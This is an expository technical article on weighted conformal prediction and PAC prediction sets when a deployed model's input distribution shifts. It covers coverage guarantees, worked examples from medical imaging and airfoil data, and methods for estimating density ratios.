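# Weighted conformal prediction and PAC prediction sets under estimated covariate shift

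## Prediction sets for a deployed model whose inputs have changed

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single prediction with a set of possible labels, built to contain the true label at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. It works with any model, however poor, and its only substantial assumption is that the labeled calibration examples come from the same distribution as the examples the model is used on. That assumption often fails in deployment. Weighted conformal prediction and PAC ("probably approximately correct") prediction sets are methods for restoring the chosen rate when the inputs have changed but the relation between inputs and labels has not.

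Diagnosis from medical images is a typical case. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained neural networks to recognise tumour tissue in microscope slides from three of the five clinics in the public CAMELYON17 collection, then calibrated the prediction sets on 1,000 labeled image patches from the same three clinics. The sets contained the true label at the target rate on further patches from those clinics, but not on patches from the other two. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics fixed this, but doing so requires labels. A hospital that has just installed such a classifier has images but no confirmed diagnoses for them.

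Coverage, the rate at which the sets contain the true label, can fall severely. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a preprint on kidney-disease risk models, coverage fell from 0.97 on the validation data to between 0.22 and 0.25 on patients from a different hospital database, against a target of 0.90. Two of the models still gave a single label for at least 99% of the new patients, so their sets looked precise but missed the true label for roughly three patients in four. Larger sets do not always prevent the loss of coverage. *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography* (2022) found both larger sets and more coverage violations at an outside hospital than on the internal test data.

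The labeled calibration data come from the source distribution P. The new inputs and their as yet unobserved labels come from the target distribution Q. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs differs between P and Q, but the distribution of the label given the input is the same. The density ratio w(x), also called the likelihood ratio or the importance weight, is the density of the input x under Q divided by its density under P.

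### Split conformal prediction

The usual form of the method is called split conformal prediction because it keeps the training data separate from the calibration data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), gives the following general version.

1. Train a model on one part of the labeled source data, and use it to define a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is large when the label y fits the model's prediction for x badly. For a classifier the score can be minus the probability that the model assigns to y; for a numerical prediction f(x) it can be the error |y − f(x)|.
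2. Compute the scores S₁, …, Sₙ of the n labeled examples in the calibration set, none of which took part in the training.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up and α is the miscoverage level, i.e. the error rate the user tolerates.
4. For a new input x, output the prediction set C(x), which holds every label y whose score s(x, y) is at or below the threshold.

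With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, k is 901, so 99 calibration scores lie above the threshold (ties aside). With n = 8, k would be 9, but there are only eight scores, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains all labels. These sets are valid but uninformative. The choice of score affects the size of the sets but not the coverage guarantee.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability. A sequence of examples is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. If the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, then so are their scores, because the score function was fixed beforehand. If there are no ties, the new score Sₙ₊₁ is therefore equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1.

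The new score is at or below the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores exactly when it is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. This happens with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α by the choice of k. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) also gives an upper limit of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) on coverage when there are no ties. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, coverage is therefore between 90% and 90.1%. These bounds hold however accurate the model is, but they require the new score to be equally likely to take any rank, which is no longer true when the inputs change.

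### A change in the mix of inputs

Prediction sets can meet a 90% coverage guarantee overall while covering a small group of patients much less often. Mehrtens and colleagues illustrate this with invented dermatology figures, in which 95% of patients are white and 5% are black, and the sets contain the true diagnosis for 92% of the white patients and 62% of the black patients. Overall coverage is then 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 62% = 90.5%.

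If the same classifier and threshold are used in a clinic where half the patients are black, and the images and diagnoses within each group are distributed as before, coverage is still 92% in one group and 62% in the other, but the average is now 77%. The model and the relation between image and diagnosis are unchanged, but the threshold is too low for the new mix because the group with the higher scores made up only a twentieth of the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues also use two groups with unequal scores to explain why the unweighted method fails. A shift in the opposite direction would not reduce coverage, but it would leave the sets larger than they need to be.

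The density ratio in this example is 0.50/0.05 = 10 for images of black patients and 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, for images of white patients. Weighted conformal prediction gives each calibration score a weight proportional to this ratio when it sets the threshold.

Tibshirani and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2019 on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise. They fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter for 90% coverage, and tested on the remaining half. They also resampled the test points to make certain values of two of the five input variables more common. Averaged over 5,000 random splits, coverage was 90.2% on the original test points and 82.2% on the resampled ones. The resampling probabilities depended only on the inputs, so the whole loss of coverage comes from the change in inputs. The comparisons between hospitals do not support the same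 conclusion, because hospitals may also differ in how common the disease is or in how their doctors assign labels.

For a fixed threshold, the coverage under Q can fall below the coverage under P by at most the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. This is because "the set contains the true label" is itself an event. The patient mixes of the two clinics above are 0.45 apart, since black patients make up 5% of one and 50% of the other. The limit is often loose. Here it is 45 percentage points, but the actual loss is 13.5, because the coverage of the two groups differs by 30 points rather than by 100.

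### Kinds of coverage

Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over test points and over the calibration samples that could have been drawn. A hospital draws one calibration sample and uses the resulting threshold on every patient, so it cares about training-conditional coverage, which is the coverage of the rule obtained from that sample.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent draws from a single distribution, training-conditional coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1) if the scores have no ties and (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number. Its mean is 1 − α and its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2). At a 90% target, the standard deviation is therefore about 3 percentage points with 100 calibration examples and just under 1 point with 1,000. More generally, the probability that coverage falls short of 1 −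 α by Δ or more is at most exp(−2nΔ²), which is 0.7% for n = 1,000 and a shortfall of 5 points. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) traces this type of bound to Vladimir Vovk's 2012 work.

This result requires the examples to be independent, not just exchangeable. It also depends on keeping the training and calibration data separate. Full conformal prediction is a variant that uses all the data for both purposes and retrains the model for every candidate label. For this variant, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which coverage is zero on nearly a fraction α of the samples. The score is artificial, but it rules out a general guarantee.

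A PAC prediction set makes the training-conditional requirement explicit. Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, define it by two numbers, the tolerated miscoverage α and a failure probability δ. In the notation used here, the set-valued rule C obtained from the calibration sample must satisfy

Pr{ Pr_Q[Y ∉ C(X)] ≤ α } ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over new examples (X, Y) from the target, and the outer one is over calibration samples from the source. The requirement is that all but a fraction δ of calibration samples produce a rule whose error rate on the target is at most α. Park and colleagues note that statisticians have long known the same requirement, without the shift, from the theory of tolerance regions. A rule that always outputs every label meets this requirement, so a useful construction must also keep the sets small.

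Without a shift, a slightly stricter threshold is enough to give a guarantee for the single rule in use. For a fixed threshold, the number of calibration examples whose true label falls outside the prediction set follows a binomial distribution. One picks the smallest sets for which that number is low enough to rule out, with confidence 1 − δ, a true error rate above α. With n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this allows about 84 errors on the calibration set, compared with 99 for ordinary split conformal prediction.

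Neither guarantee ensures coverage for each individual patient. When the inputs are continuous, no informative method can guarantee coverage of at least 1 − α at every input x for all distributions. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this with a small perturbation. They take any input x and any label y, and mix into the distribution a share ε of examples that all equal (x, y). The true label at x is now y, so a method with the guarantee must include y there with probability at least 1 − α. The distributions of samples of size n before and after the change are within total variation distance nε of each other, and ε can be arbitrarily small, so the method must include y at x with probability at least 1 − α even without the perturbation. This holds for every label at every input, so the method's sets carry no information, and for numerical labels their expected length is infinite. *A Few Observations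 on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) contrasts this impossibility with coverage given the calibration sample, which is straightforward for split conformal methods.

A rule with coverage of at least 1 − α at every input would keep that coverage under any covariate shift, because the shift changes how often each input occurs but not the coverage at that input. The impossibility result above means that no such rule is available, so methods for covariate shift aim at one particular target distribution Q and require some knowledge of it.

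Coverage within groups or classes lies in between. It can be achieved with a separate threshold for each group if each has enough calibration examples, which is hard to arrange for rare diseases. Marginal coverage does not guarantee it. On skin-lesion images with seven diagnoses, Mehrtens and colleagues found that the prediction sets over-covered ordinary moles and under-covered every other class, including melanoma, while overall coverage was at the promised level. Weighted conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage under Q, and the PAC constructions guarantee training-conditional coverage under Q, but melanoma can remain under-covered even when either guarantee holds.

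### Conditions for reweighting

Reweighting old labeled examples for a new population requires, first, that the distribution of the label given the input be the same under P and Q. For example, a skin image of a given appearance must have the same chance of showing melanoma at both clinics. No amount of unlabeled target data can confirm this, and if it is false, the density ratio of the inputs does not describe the whole change.

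The second condition is that every kind of input that occurs under Q can also occur under P (formally, the target's input distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the source's). If some target inputs never arise under the source, there are no calibration scores for them to reweight. A change of equipment can come close to violating this condition. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, scanned the same 449 slides of prostate biopsies on two makes of scanner, so only the images differed. With a system trained only on images from the first make, the error rate on images from the second exceeded the tolerated rate at every level they tested. If no image from one scanner could pass for an image from the other, reweighting could not correct this. The PAC construction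 of Park and colleagues requires a somewhat stronger condition than overlap, a finite upper bound B on the density ratio, which is 10 in the dermatology example.

Third, the ratio must be known or estimable from the inputs alone. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that weighted conformal prediction needs the ratio only up to a constant factor, because the factor cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to one. Park and colleagues describe a favourable case, in which a car's vision system is trained on daytime and night-time images and then used only at night. If half the source images show night scenes, and these resemble the ones the car will meet, the ratio is 2 for night images and 0 for the rest. Such exact ratios are rare outside designed experiments. The preprint *KMM-CP* (2026) restates that when the ratio is estimated, the finite-sample guarantee no longer holds as it stands, and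 coverage depends on the estimate's accuracy.

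## Weighted conformal prediction when the density ratio is known

After a covariate shift, the new score is more likely to take some ranks among the calibration scores than others, but if the density ratio w is known, the probability of each rank is known too. Tibshirani and colleagues used this fact in 2019 to develop weighted conformal prediction, which changes the threshold but not the model or the scores. The preprint *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) calls it the standard tool for the problem.

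### The algorithm

The method needs the calibration scores S₁, …, Sₙ, their inputs X₁, …, Xₙ, and the function w. For a new input x, it works as follows.

1. Compute the weight w(Xᵢ) of every calibration input and the weight w(x) of the new input.
2. Add up all n + 1 weights and call the total W(x). Divide each weight by W(x), so that the resulting shares sum to one.
3. Place each calibration example's share at its score Sᵢ. Place the new input's share at +∞, because its label, and therefore its score, is unknown.
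4. Take the weighted quantile as the threshold. This is the smallest value t for which the shares at or below t add up to at least 1 − α. If all the calibration shares together fall short of 1 − α, the threshold is infinite.
5. Output every label y whose score s(x, y) is at or below the threshold.

If all weights are equal, each share is 1/(n + 1) and the procedure reduces to ordinary split conformal prediction. Otherwise the threshold depends on the new input. A larger w(x) places a larger share of the total weight at infinity, which can raise the threshold but never lower it. Inputs that are much more common under Q than under P therefore get the most conservative thresholds. The extra computation is small, since a program can sort the scores and compute the running total of their weights once, then find the first score at which that total reaches (1 − α)W(x) for each new input.

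An unknown constant factor in w cancels in step 2 only if it is the same for the calibration inputs and the new input. Rescaling only the calibration weights to sum to one would therefore give the new input a meaningless share of the total weight.

### A worked example

Suppose nine calibration examples have the scores 1, 2, …, 9, and α is 0.2. The unweighted threshold is the eighth smallest score, since 0.8 × 10 = 8.

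Now suppose that the first six examples have weight 1 and the last three, with scores 7, 8 and 9, have weight 3. The inputs the model handles badly then count three times as much under the target as the others. The running total of the calibration weights is 6 at score 6, 9 at score 7, 12 at score 8 and 15 at score 9. The threshold is the first score at which the running total reaches 80% of W(x).

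| Weight of the new input | Total W(x) | 80% of the total | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 12.8 | 9 |
| 3 | 18 | 14.4 | 9 |
| 3.75 | 18.75 | 15 | 9 |
| 4 | 19 | 15.2 | infinite |

With a weight of 4, all nine calibration examples together do not reach 80% of the total, and the prediction set contains every label.

Testing one label at a time gives the same sets. Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, give each candidate label y a p-value, which is the new input's share plus the shares of all calibration examples with scores at least as large as s(x, y). The prediction set contains the labels with p-values above α. For a new input of weight 1, a label with score 8.5 has a p-value of (1 + 3)/16 = 0.25 and is included, while a label with score 9.5 has a p-value of 1/16 and is excluded. For a new input of weight 4, every p-value is at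 least 4/19, or about 0.21, so every label stays in the set.

### Why the weights restore coverage

The proof combines the n calibration examples and the new example, with its true label, into one unordered collection z₁, …, zₙ₊₁, then finds the probability that each of them is the new one. Each zᵢ consists of an input xᵢ and a label yᵢ. Barber and Tibshirani call the collection the bag of data.

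1. Under covariate shift, the density of an example (x, y) under Q is w(x) times its density under P, because only the density of the input changes.
2. If zᵢ is the new example and the rest are calibration examples, the joint density of the data is the product of the source densities of all n + 1 examples, multiplied by w(xᵢ).
3. That product is the same whichever example is the new one, so it cancels when the possibilities are compared. Given the bag, the probability that zᵢ is the new example is therefore w(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all n + 1 weights.
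4. Given the bag, the new score thus equals the score of zᵢ with exactly the probability that the algorithm uses as its share. By the definition of the weighted quantile, the shares at or below it add up to at least 1 − α, so the new score is at or below it with at least that probability.
5. This holds for every bag, so it also holds on average over bags.

The dermatology example, in which the share of black patients rises from 5% to 50%, can be used to check step 3. Suppose the bag holds two calibration patients and one new patient, and one of the three is black and two are white. The weights are 10, 0.526 and 0.526, so the black patient is the new one with probability 10/11.05, or 90.5%. Direct calculation gives the same figure. The probability of two white calibration patients followed by a black new patient is 0.95² × 0.5 = 0.451. The probability of one black and one white calibration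 patient, in either order, followed by a white new patient is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.0475. The first probability is 90.5% of the sum. Without a shift, each of the three would be the new patient with probability one third.

The quantile in step 4 uses the new example's true score, but the algorithm uses infinity instead. Moving that score's share to infinity can only raise the quantile, so a true score at or below the original quantile is also at or below the new one. If the true score is above the original quantile, moving its share to infinity leaves the quantile unchanged, so the score is still above it. The substitution therefore never changes whether the set contains the true label.

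Leaving out the share at infinity can push coverage below the target. With ten equally weighted scores, no ties and a 90% target, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, and coverage would be only 9/11, or about 82%. The effect shrinks as the calibration set grows, and some theory studies the quantile without this share. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), also a preprint, gives a separate result for the quantile that includes the new input's share.

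Tibshirani and colleagues derive the guarantee from a more general property, which they call weighted exchangeability. Random variables V₁, …, Vₙ are weighted exchangeable if their joint density has the form

f(v₁, …, vₙ) = w₁(v₁) × … × wₙ(vₙ) × g(v₁, …, vₙ),

where g does not depend on the order of its arguments. If all the weight functions equal 1, this is ordinary exchangeability. For covariate shift, with n + 1 examples, the calibration examples have weight function 1, the new example has weight function w(x), and g is the product of the source densities. The definition also allows dependent data, and it covers independent examples that each come from a different distribution, such as records pooled from several hospitals. In general, however, the shares are then sums over all orderings of the data, which are too numerous to compute directly. Under covariate shift with a single source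 those sums collapse to the simple shares of step 2 of the algorithm.

The proof holds even if the model is poor or the ratio is unbounded. Pournaderi (2026) points out in the preprint *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* that the ratio can be unbounded. If the inputs follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and their mean moves from 0 to μ, the ratio is exp(μx − μ²/2), which is unbounded for μ ≠ 0, yet weighted conformal prediction keeps its full coverage guarantee. The PAC construction of Park and colleagues requires a finite bound B, so it would have to be changed to apply to this case. However, the weighted guarantee is only marginal, so an unlucky calibration sample can lower coverage for all of a hospital's patients.

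### When the set contains every label

The threshold is infinite exactly when the calibration weights make up less than a fraction 1 − α of the total. Write A for the sum of the calibration weights. The condition is then A < (1 − α)(A + w(x)), and moving the terms in A to one side gives

w(x) > α/(1 − α) × A.

In the worked example, the right-hand side is 0.25 × 15 = 3.75. At a 90% target, the factor α/(1 − α) is 1/9, so a new input's prediction set contains every label only when the input's weight exceeds one ninth of the calibration set's total weight.

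This condition does not depend on the scores, so neither a better model nor a different score would help. The cause is a shortage of calibration examples that resemble the target. It follows from the proof that only an infinite threshold is safe when the condition holds. If the new input's share exceeds α, then given the bag, that example is the new one with probability above α. Missing its label then would push the miscoverage for the bag above α, and any finite threshold could miss it because its score could be the highest of all.

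If w is the exact density ratio, its mean under P is one, and A is roughly n when the weights are not too uneven. The set then contains every label when w(x) exceeds about nα/(1 − α). At the dermatology clinic, images of black patients have weight 10, so at a 90% target their prediction sets contain every label if there are fewer than about 90 calibration images. With 1,000 calibration images, w(x) would have to exceed about 111. How often such sets occur depends on how large and uneven the ratio is.

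### Excess coverage and randomized thresholds

The upper limit on the coverage of split conformal prediction does not carry over to the weighted method. Tibshirani and colleagues found no comparable limit without further conditions on the weights. The running total of the shares rises in jumps as large as the largest single share, so at the weighted quantile it can exceed 1 − α by nearly that much.

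Adding a tenth example, with score 9.5 and weight 1, to the worked example shows the overshoot. The total weight is now 16, with 12 at or below score 8 and 15 at or below score 9, so the 80% quantile is 9. Given this bag, the set misses the true label only if the new example is the tenth one, which has probability 1/16. Coverage is therefore 93.75% instead of 80%.

The preprint *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Li, 2026) analyses a randomized rule whose marginal coverage is exactly 1 − α for any score function fixed in advance. For each new input, the rule draws one random number U between 0 and 1 and multiplies the new input's share in the p-value by U, along with the shares of any calibration scores that tie with the candidate label's score. It keeps a label if the resulting p-value exceeds α. Its sets are never larger than those of the rule without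 randomization.

For the new input of weight 4 in the worked example, this randomization gives a threshold of 8 if U is at most 0.2, 9 if U is between 0.2 and 0.95, and infinity if U is above 0.95, ignoring ties. The set contains every label in one draw out of twenty instead of every time. The drawback is that two patients with identical images can receive different sets, which may be hard to defend in a clinic. The exact coverage is also an average over U, so it does not help a patient whose draw gave a small set that misses the diagnosis.

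Li also identifies the score that gives the smallest sets. For numerical labels, it is 1/f(y | x), where f(y | x) is the conditional density of the label given the input. With this score, the randomized rule has the smallest expected set size under Q among all rules that are valid for every weighted exchangeable distribution of the kind that covariate shift with ratio w produces. For a classifier, the corresponding score is one divided by the true probability of the label, which ranks labels in the same order as the negative of that probability.

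The density ratio does not appear in this score because it cancels. Including a label y at input x increases the expected set size under Q in proportion to w(x) and the coverage in proportion to w(x) × f(y | x), so the size added per unit of coverage is 1/f(y | x), with or without a shift. A user who knows the conditional density can therefore keep the same score for every target and change only the calibration weights. In practice the conditional density is estimated. The randomized rule still has exact coverage if the estimate comes from separate data, but the sets need not be the smallest possible, and an estimate fitted to source data may be poor where the target has most of its inputs.

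### Where a known ratio can come from

The ratio is easiest to know when only the mix of a few groups has changed, as in the dermatology example. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a version with two hospitals. Hospital A has labeled records that include a sensitive yes-or-no attribute, such as the patient's sex. Hospital B wants prediction intervals for its patients but, for privacy, gives A only their other measurements and the overall fraction of patients with the attribute. If, within each group, the measurements have the same distribution at both hospitals, and so do the outcomes given the measurements, then a record's weight is its group's share of patients at B divided by that group's share at A.

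In this scheme, Hospital A does not know the attribute of an individual patient at B, so the patient's weight w(x) could be either of two values. Using the larger value is safe because increasing this weight never lowers the threshold.

In another example from the same paper, the inputs are thousands of genetic measurements per person, the label is life expectancy, and the mix of ancestries changes. The density ratio would be very hard to estimate with so many measurements, but the ratio of the ancestry shares is enough if the distribution of the measurements within each ancestry group is unchanged and life expectancy depends on ancestry only through the measurements. Both examples avoid an estimation problem by assuming that something stays constant within groups, and the method's guarantee depends on that assumption.

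The density ratio is also known when the user chooses the target distribution. For example, a user may want coverage for patients similar to one with input x₀, even if nothing has changed since calibration. Weighting each calibration example by a kernel, a function that decreases with distance from x₀, gives marginal coverage under a target distribution concentrated around x₀. Tibshirani and colleagues note that this works for one x₀ fixed in advance, and that the rule must be recomputed for a different x₀.

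Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a way to do this called randomly-localized conformal prediction. For each new input, it draws a random centre nearby, using the kernel as the sampling density, and weights the examples by the kernel's value between their inputs and the centre. Given the centre, the new input follows the source distribution reweighted by the kernel. This is a covariate shift with a known ratio, so coverage given the centre is at least 1 − α. A narrower kernel brings this closer to coverage at a single input, but leaves fewer calibration examples with appreciable weight. With continuous inputs, once the kernel is narrow enough, the new input's share of the total weight exceeds α and the set contains every label. This is consistent with the general result that informative sets cannot guarantee coverage at every input.

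### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on the airfoil data with a ratio they had set themselves. The label is the sound pressure level of NASA airfoils, and the five inputs are the logarithm of the sound's frequency, the angle of attack, the chord length, the air speed and the logarithm of a boundary-layer thickness called the suction-side displacement thickness. To create the shift, they resampled 25% of the points in the test half, with replacement, with probabilities proportional to

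w(x) = exp(−x₁ + x₅),

where x₁ is the log frequency and x₅ the log thickness. This kind of reweighting is known as exponential tilting. It favours low frequencies and large thicknesses, and a difference of one unit in either variable changes the weight by a factor of about 2.7. The spread of the sound levels varies with these two inputs, so a change in their distribution can be expected to affect the coverage of intervals with a fixed width.

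The target was 90%, and the table gives average coverage over the 5,000 random splits.

| Calibration | Test points | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | original | 90.2% |
| Unweighted | resampled | 82.2% |
| True weights | resampled | 90.8% |
| Weights estimated by logistic regression | resampled | 91.0% |
| Weights estimated by random forest | resampled | 91.0% |

On average, the true weights recovered all of the lost coverage. But coverage varied more from split to split than it did for the unweighted method without a shift. Tibshirani and colleagues attributed this to a smaller effective sample size, the number of unweighted examples that would give about the same precision. To check, they reran the unweighted method on the original test points with the calibration set cut to that size in each split. The spread in coverage closely matched that of the weighted method, so shifting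 the weight onto fewer examples seems to explain the extra variation.

To estimate the weights, the researchers trained a classifier, either logistic regression or a random forest, to distinguish the calibration inputs from the resampled test inputs, and used its odds as the density ratio. Coverage was only slightly more variable than with the true weights. The setting was favourable, however, because there were only five inputs and the logarithm of the true ratio was exactly linear in them, as logistic regression assumes. The random forest did not assume linearity, but in about 2% of cases it assigned a probability of exactly 1 to the test class, which implies an infinite weight. The researchers therefore limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

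Intervals computed with the true weights were longer than unweighted intervals calibrated at the same effective sample size. Tibshirani and colleagues expected this because they had fitted the regression to source data without adjusting it for the shifted inputs. Interval lengths varied more with random-forest weights than with logistic-regression weights, and in some splits the random-forest intervals were much longer. These comparisons use the median length over the test points in each split, so they would not reveal infinite intervals at fewer than half of the points.

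The researchers also applied estimated weights to the original test points, where the correct weights are all equal. Logistic regression gave almost the same coverage and lengths as no weighting. The random forest gave slightly more variable results because it is more flexible and fit chance differences between two samples from the same distribution.

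## Estimating the density ratio from unlabeled data

Few users know the density ratio w(x), but many have unlabeled inputs from both populations. For example, a hospital that installs a classifier has images of its own patients, and it can often obtain images from the clinics where the developers calibrated the classifier. The ratio depends only on the inputs, so these two sets of images are enough to estimate it.

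The usual methods estimate the ratio or the weights directly rather than estimating the two densities separately and dividing one by the other, because, as *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) notes, the division magnifies the errors. If the source density at some input is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.005, the estimated ratio is twice as large as it should be. Density estimates also get worse quickly as the number of input variables grows.

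### Odds from a source-versus-target classifier

The most common method turns the problem into classification. The user pools N source inputs with m target inputs, marks each as source or target, and trains a classifier to predict the probability g(x) that an input x from the pool came from the target. *Optimal Aggregation of Prediction Intervals under Unsupervised Domain Shift* (2024) derives the ratio from this probability with Bayes' rule. Here p and q denote the input densities under P and Q.

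1. At input x, the pool contains target and source inputs in the proportion m × q(x) to N × p(x), so the ideal classifier gives g(x) = m q(x) / (m q(x) + N p(x)).
2. The odds are therefore g(x)/(1 − g(x)) = (m/N) × q(x)/p(x).
3. Solving for the ratio gives w(x) = (N/m) × g(x)/(1 − g(x)).

In the dermatology example, suppose the pool holds 2,000 source images, 100 of them of black patients, and 500 target images, 250 of them of black patients. An image of a black patient comes from the target with probability 250/350, or 71%. The odds are 2.5, and multiplying by N/m = 2,000/500 gives the correct ratio of 10. For white patients, the odds are 250/1,900 and the ratio is 0.53. The factor N/m cancels in weighted conformal prediction, but a method that compares w(x) with a bound B must include it.

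The result is a function that gives a weight for any input, including new ones. Its accuracy depends on whether the classifier's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the inputs with a predicted probability of 70% really come from the target. (This is unrelated to the calibration set.) Small errors in the probability change the weight most when the probability is near 1. With equally large samples, a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, and 0.999 gives 999. *KMM-CP* gives a general example. If the true probability is 1 − d and the classifier predicts 1 − d², the error is less than d, but the weight is about 1/d² instead of 1/d. For d = 0.01, that is 9,999 instead of 99.

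Such errors occur at inputs that are rare under the source, and capping the weights limits them. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) shows that if the classifier's loss is close to the lowest possible, its odds are the exact ratio of two distributions close to the true ones, and the weights are usable after suitable truncation. It also notes that logistic regression is the right model when P and Q belong to the same exponential family. For example, the log ratio of two normal densities with equal variance is linear in x. If the variances differ, the log ratio also includes an x² term, and logistic regression on x alone gives the wrong ratio no matter how much data it is trained on.

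It is a bad sign if the classifier separates the two samples almost perfectly. A classifier trained on images may recognise the target clinic by a scanner's border or compression pattern. It then gives the calibration images weights near zero and the new images enormous weights, so the prediction sets contain every label. Including every label is the only safe answer if the two populations do not overlap, but if the border has no bearing on the diagnosis, the method has discarded usable calibration data. Such separation is more likely with high-dimensional inputs because they offer more ways to tell two finite samples apart.

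### Least-squares importance fitting

Least-squares importance fitting, which Takafumi Kanamori, Shohei Hido and Masashi Sugiyama published in 2009, fits a function r(x) to the ratio itself by minimising the mean squared error under the source. The true ratio is unknown, but expanding the square removes the need for it. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (2026) writes the expansion as

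½ E_P[(w(X) − r(X))²] = ½ E_P[r(X)²] − E_Q[r(X)] + constant.

The middle term follows from the definition of the ratio, since averaging w(X) r(X) under P equals averaging r(X) under Q. The constant does not depend on r. The other two terms are averages, one over source inputs and one over target inputs, so the user can compute them from samples.

The usual model is a weighted sum of fixed functions, r(x) = β₁ψ₁(x) + … + β_bψ_b(x), often bell-shaped functions centred on target inputs. Let H be the matrix of source averages of the products ψ_k(x)ψ_l(x), and h the vector of target averages of ψ_l(x). In the unconstrained version, known as uLSIF, a penalty on the squared coefficients leads to the closed-form solution

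β = (H + λI)⁻¹ h,

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The coefficients can be negative, so *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift* (2017) replaces negative ratios by zero. The original version instead requires nonnegative coefficients and needs a quadratic program. Users can choose λ and the width of the bells by leave-one-out cross-validation, as *Condition Number Analysis of Kernel-based Density Ratio Estimation* (2009) describes.

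The dermatology example shows the effect of the penalty. Let ψ₁ be 1 for images of black patients and 0 otherwise, and ψ₂ the reverse. Then H is diagonal with entries 0.05 and 0.95, and h is (0.5, 0.5). Without a penalty, the coefficients are 0.5/0.05 = 10 and 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53, the true ratios. With λ = 0.05, they are 0.5/0.10 = 5 and 0.5/1.00 = 0.5. The penalty halves the weight of the group that is rare in the source and barely changes the other. Even without a penalty, the estimate is less reliable where the source has few inputs, because the squared error is averaged over the source and errors there add little to it.

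In one example in *Locally Optimized Random Forests* (2019), the root-mean-square error of the estimated ratio was 0.139 for uLSIF and 0.355 for a random-forest classifier, though one example is not enough to rank the methods. A more recent variant, in the preprint *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026), keeps the objective but fits a neural network and constrains the second moment of the ratio, which limits how uneven the weights can be. Theoretical guarantees for all these fits are limited because, according to *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), existing results on estimation error mostly assume a bounded ratio, which excludes even a normal distribution whose mean has shifted.

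### Kernel mean matching

Kernel mean matching chooses a weight for each calibration input so that weighted source averages match target averages. If φ(x) is a list of functions of the input, x₁, …, xₙ are the calibration inputs and z₁, …, z_m the target inputs, it minimises

‖ (1/n) Σ wᵢ φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ φ(zⱼ) ‖²

over weights between 0 and a chosen limit B whose average is close to one. The user does not write out the list φ. A kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs, stands in for it, because the squared distance depends only on the kernel's values for pairs of inputs. With a suitable kernel, the list is rich enough that two distributions with the same averages must be identical. The distance between the two sets of averages is called the maximum mean discrepancy.

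The limit B prevents any single input from receiving a very large weight, but it can also prevent the weighted source from matching the target. In the dermatology example, black patients make up 5% of the source, so with B = 5 they can supply at most about 25% of the weighted sample, while their target share is 50%. The result also depends on the kernel's width. A very wide kernel hardly distinguishes between inputs, and a very narrow one treats each input as similar only to itself. A good width is hard to find in high dimensions because distances between pairs of inputs tend to become nearly equal.

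Kernel mean matching produces n weights rather than a function, so it gives no weight for a new input. *KMM-CP* therefore omits the probability mass that weighted conformal prediction places at infinity for the new input, and uses one threshold for every new input. Its coverage guarantee is asymptotic and requires the discrepancy to go to zero and the effective sample size to grow without limit.

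### Ratios on learned features

None of these methods works well on raw images, which have too many pixels. Practitioners therefore often estimate the ratio on learned features, such as the last hidden layer of the prediction network, or on a classifier's output probabilities. Inputs that differ only in irrelevant detail then get similar values, and two samples that barely overlap as images may overlap as features.

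This requires the distribution of the label given the features to be the same under P and Q, which does not follow from covariate shift in the original inputs. Suppose that two kinds of image, A and B, have identical features but show melanoma in 10% and 50% of cases, respectively, at every clinic. If A makes up 90% of the images with these features at the old clinics and 50% at the new one, the chance of melanoma given the features rises from 14% to 30%, and reweighting the features cannot correct the difference.

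The problem disappears if the features retain everything in the image that is relevant to the diagnosis, since A and B would then have the same chance of melanoma, provided that the nonconformity score also uses only those features. It also disappears if the features retain everything that changed between the populations, because A and B would then occur in the same proportion at both clinics. The exact probability g(x) from a source-versus-target classifier retains this information, since w(x) depends on x only through g(x), but an estimated probability might not. Some PAC constructions group inputs into bins and compute an interval for the ratio in each bin.

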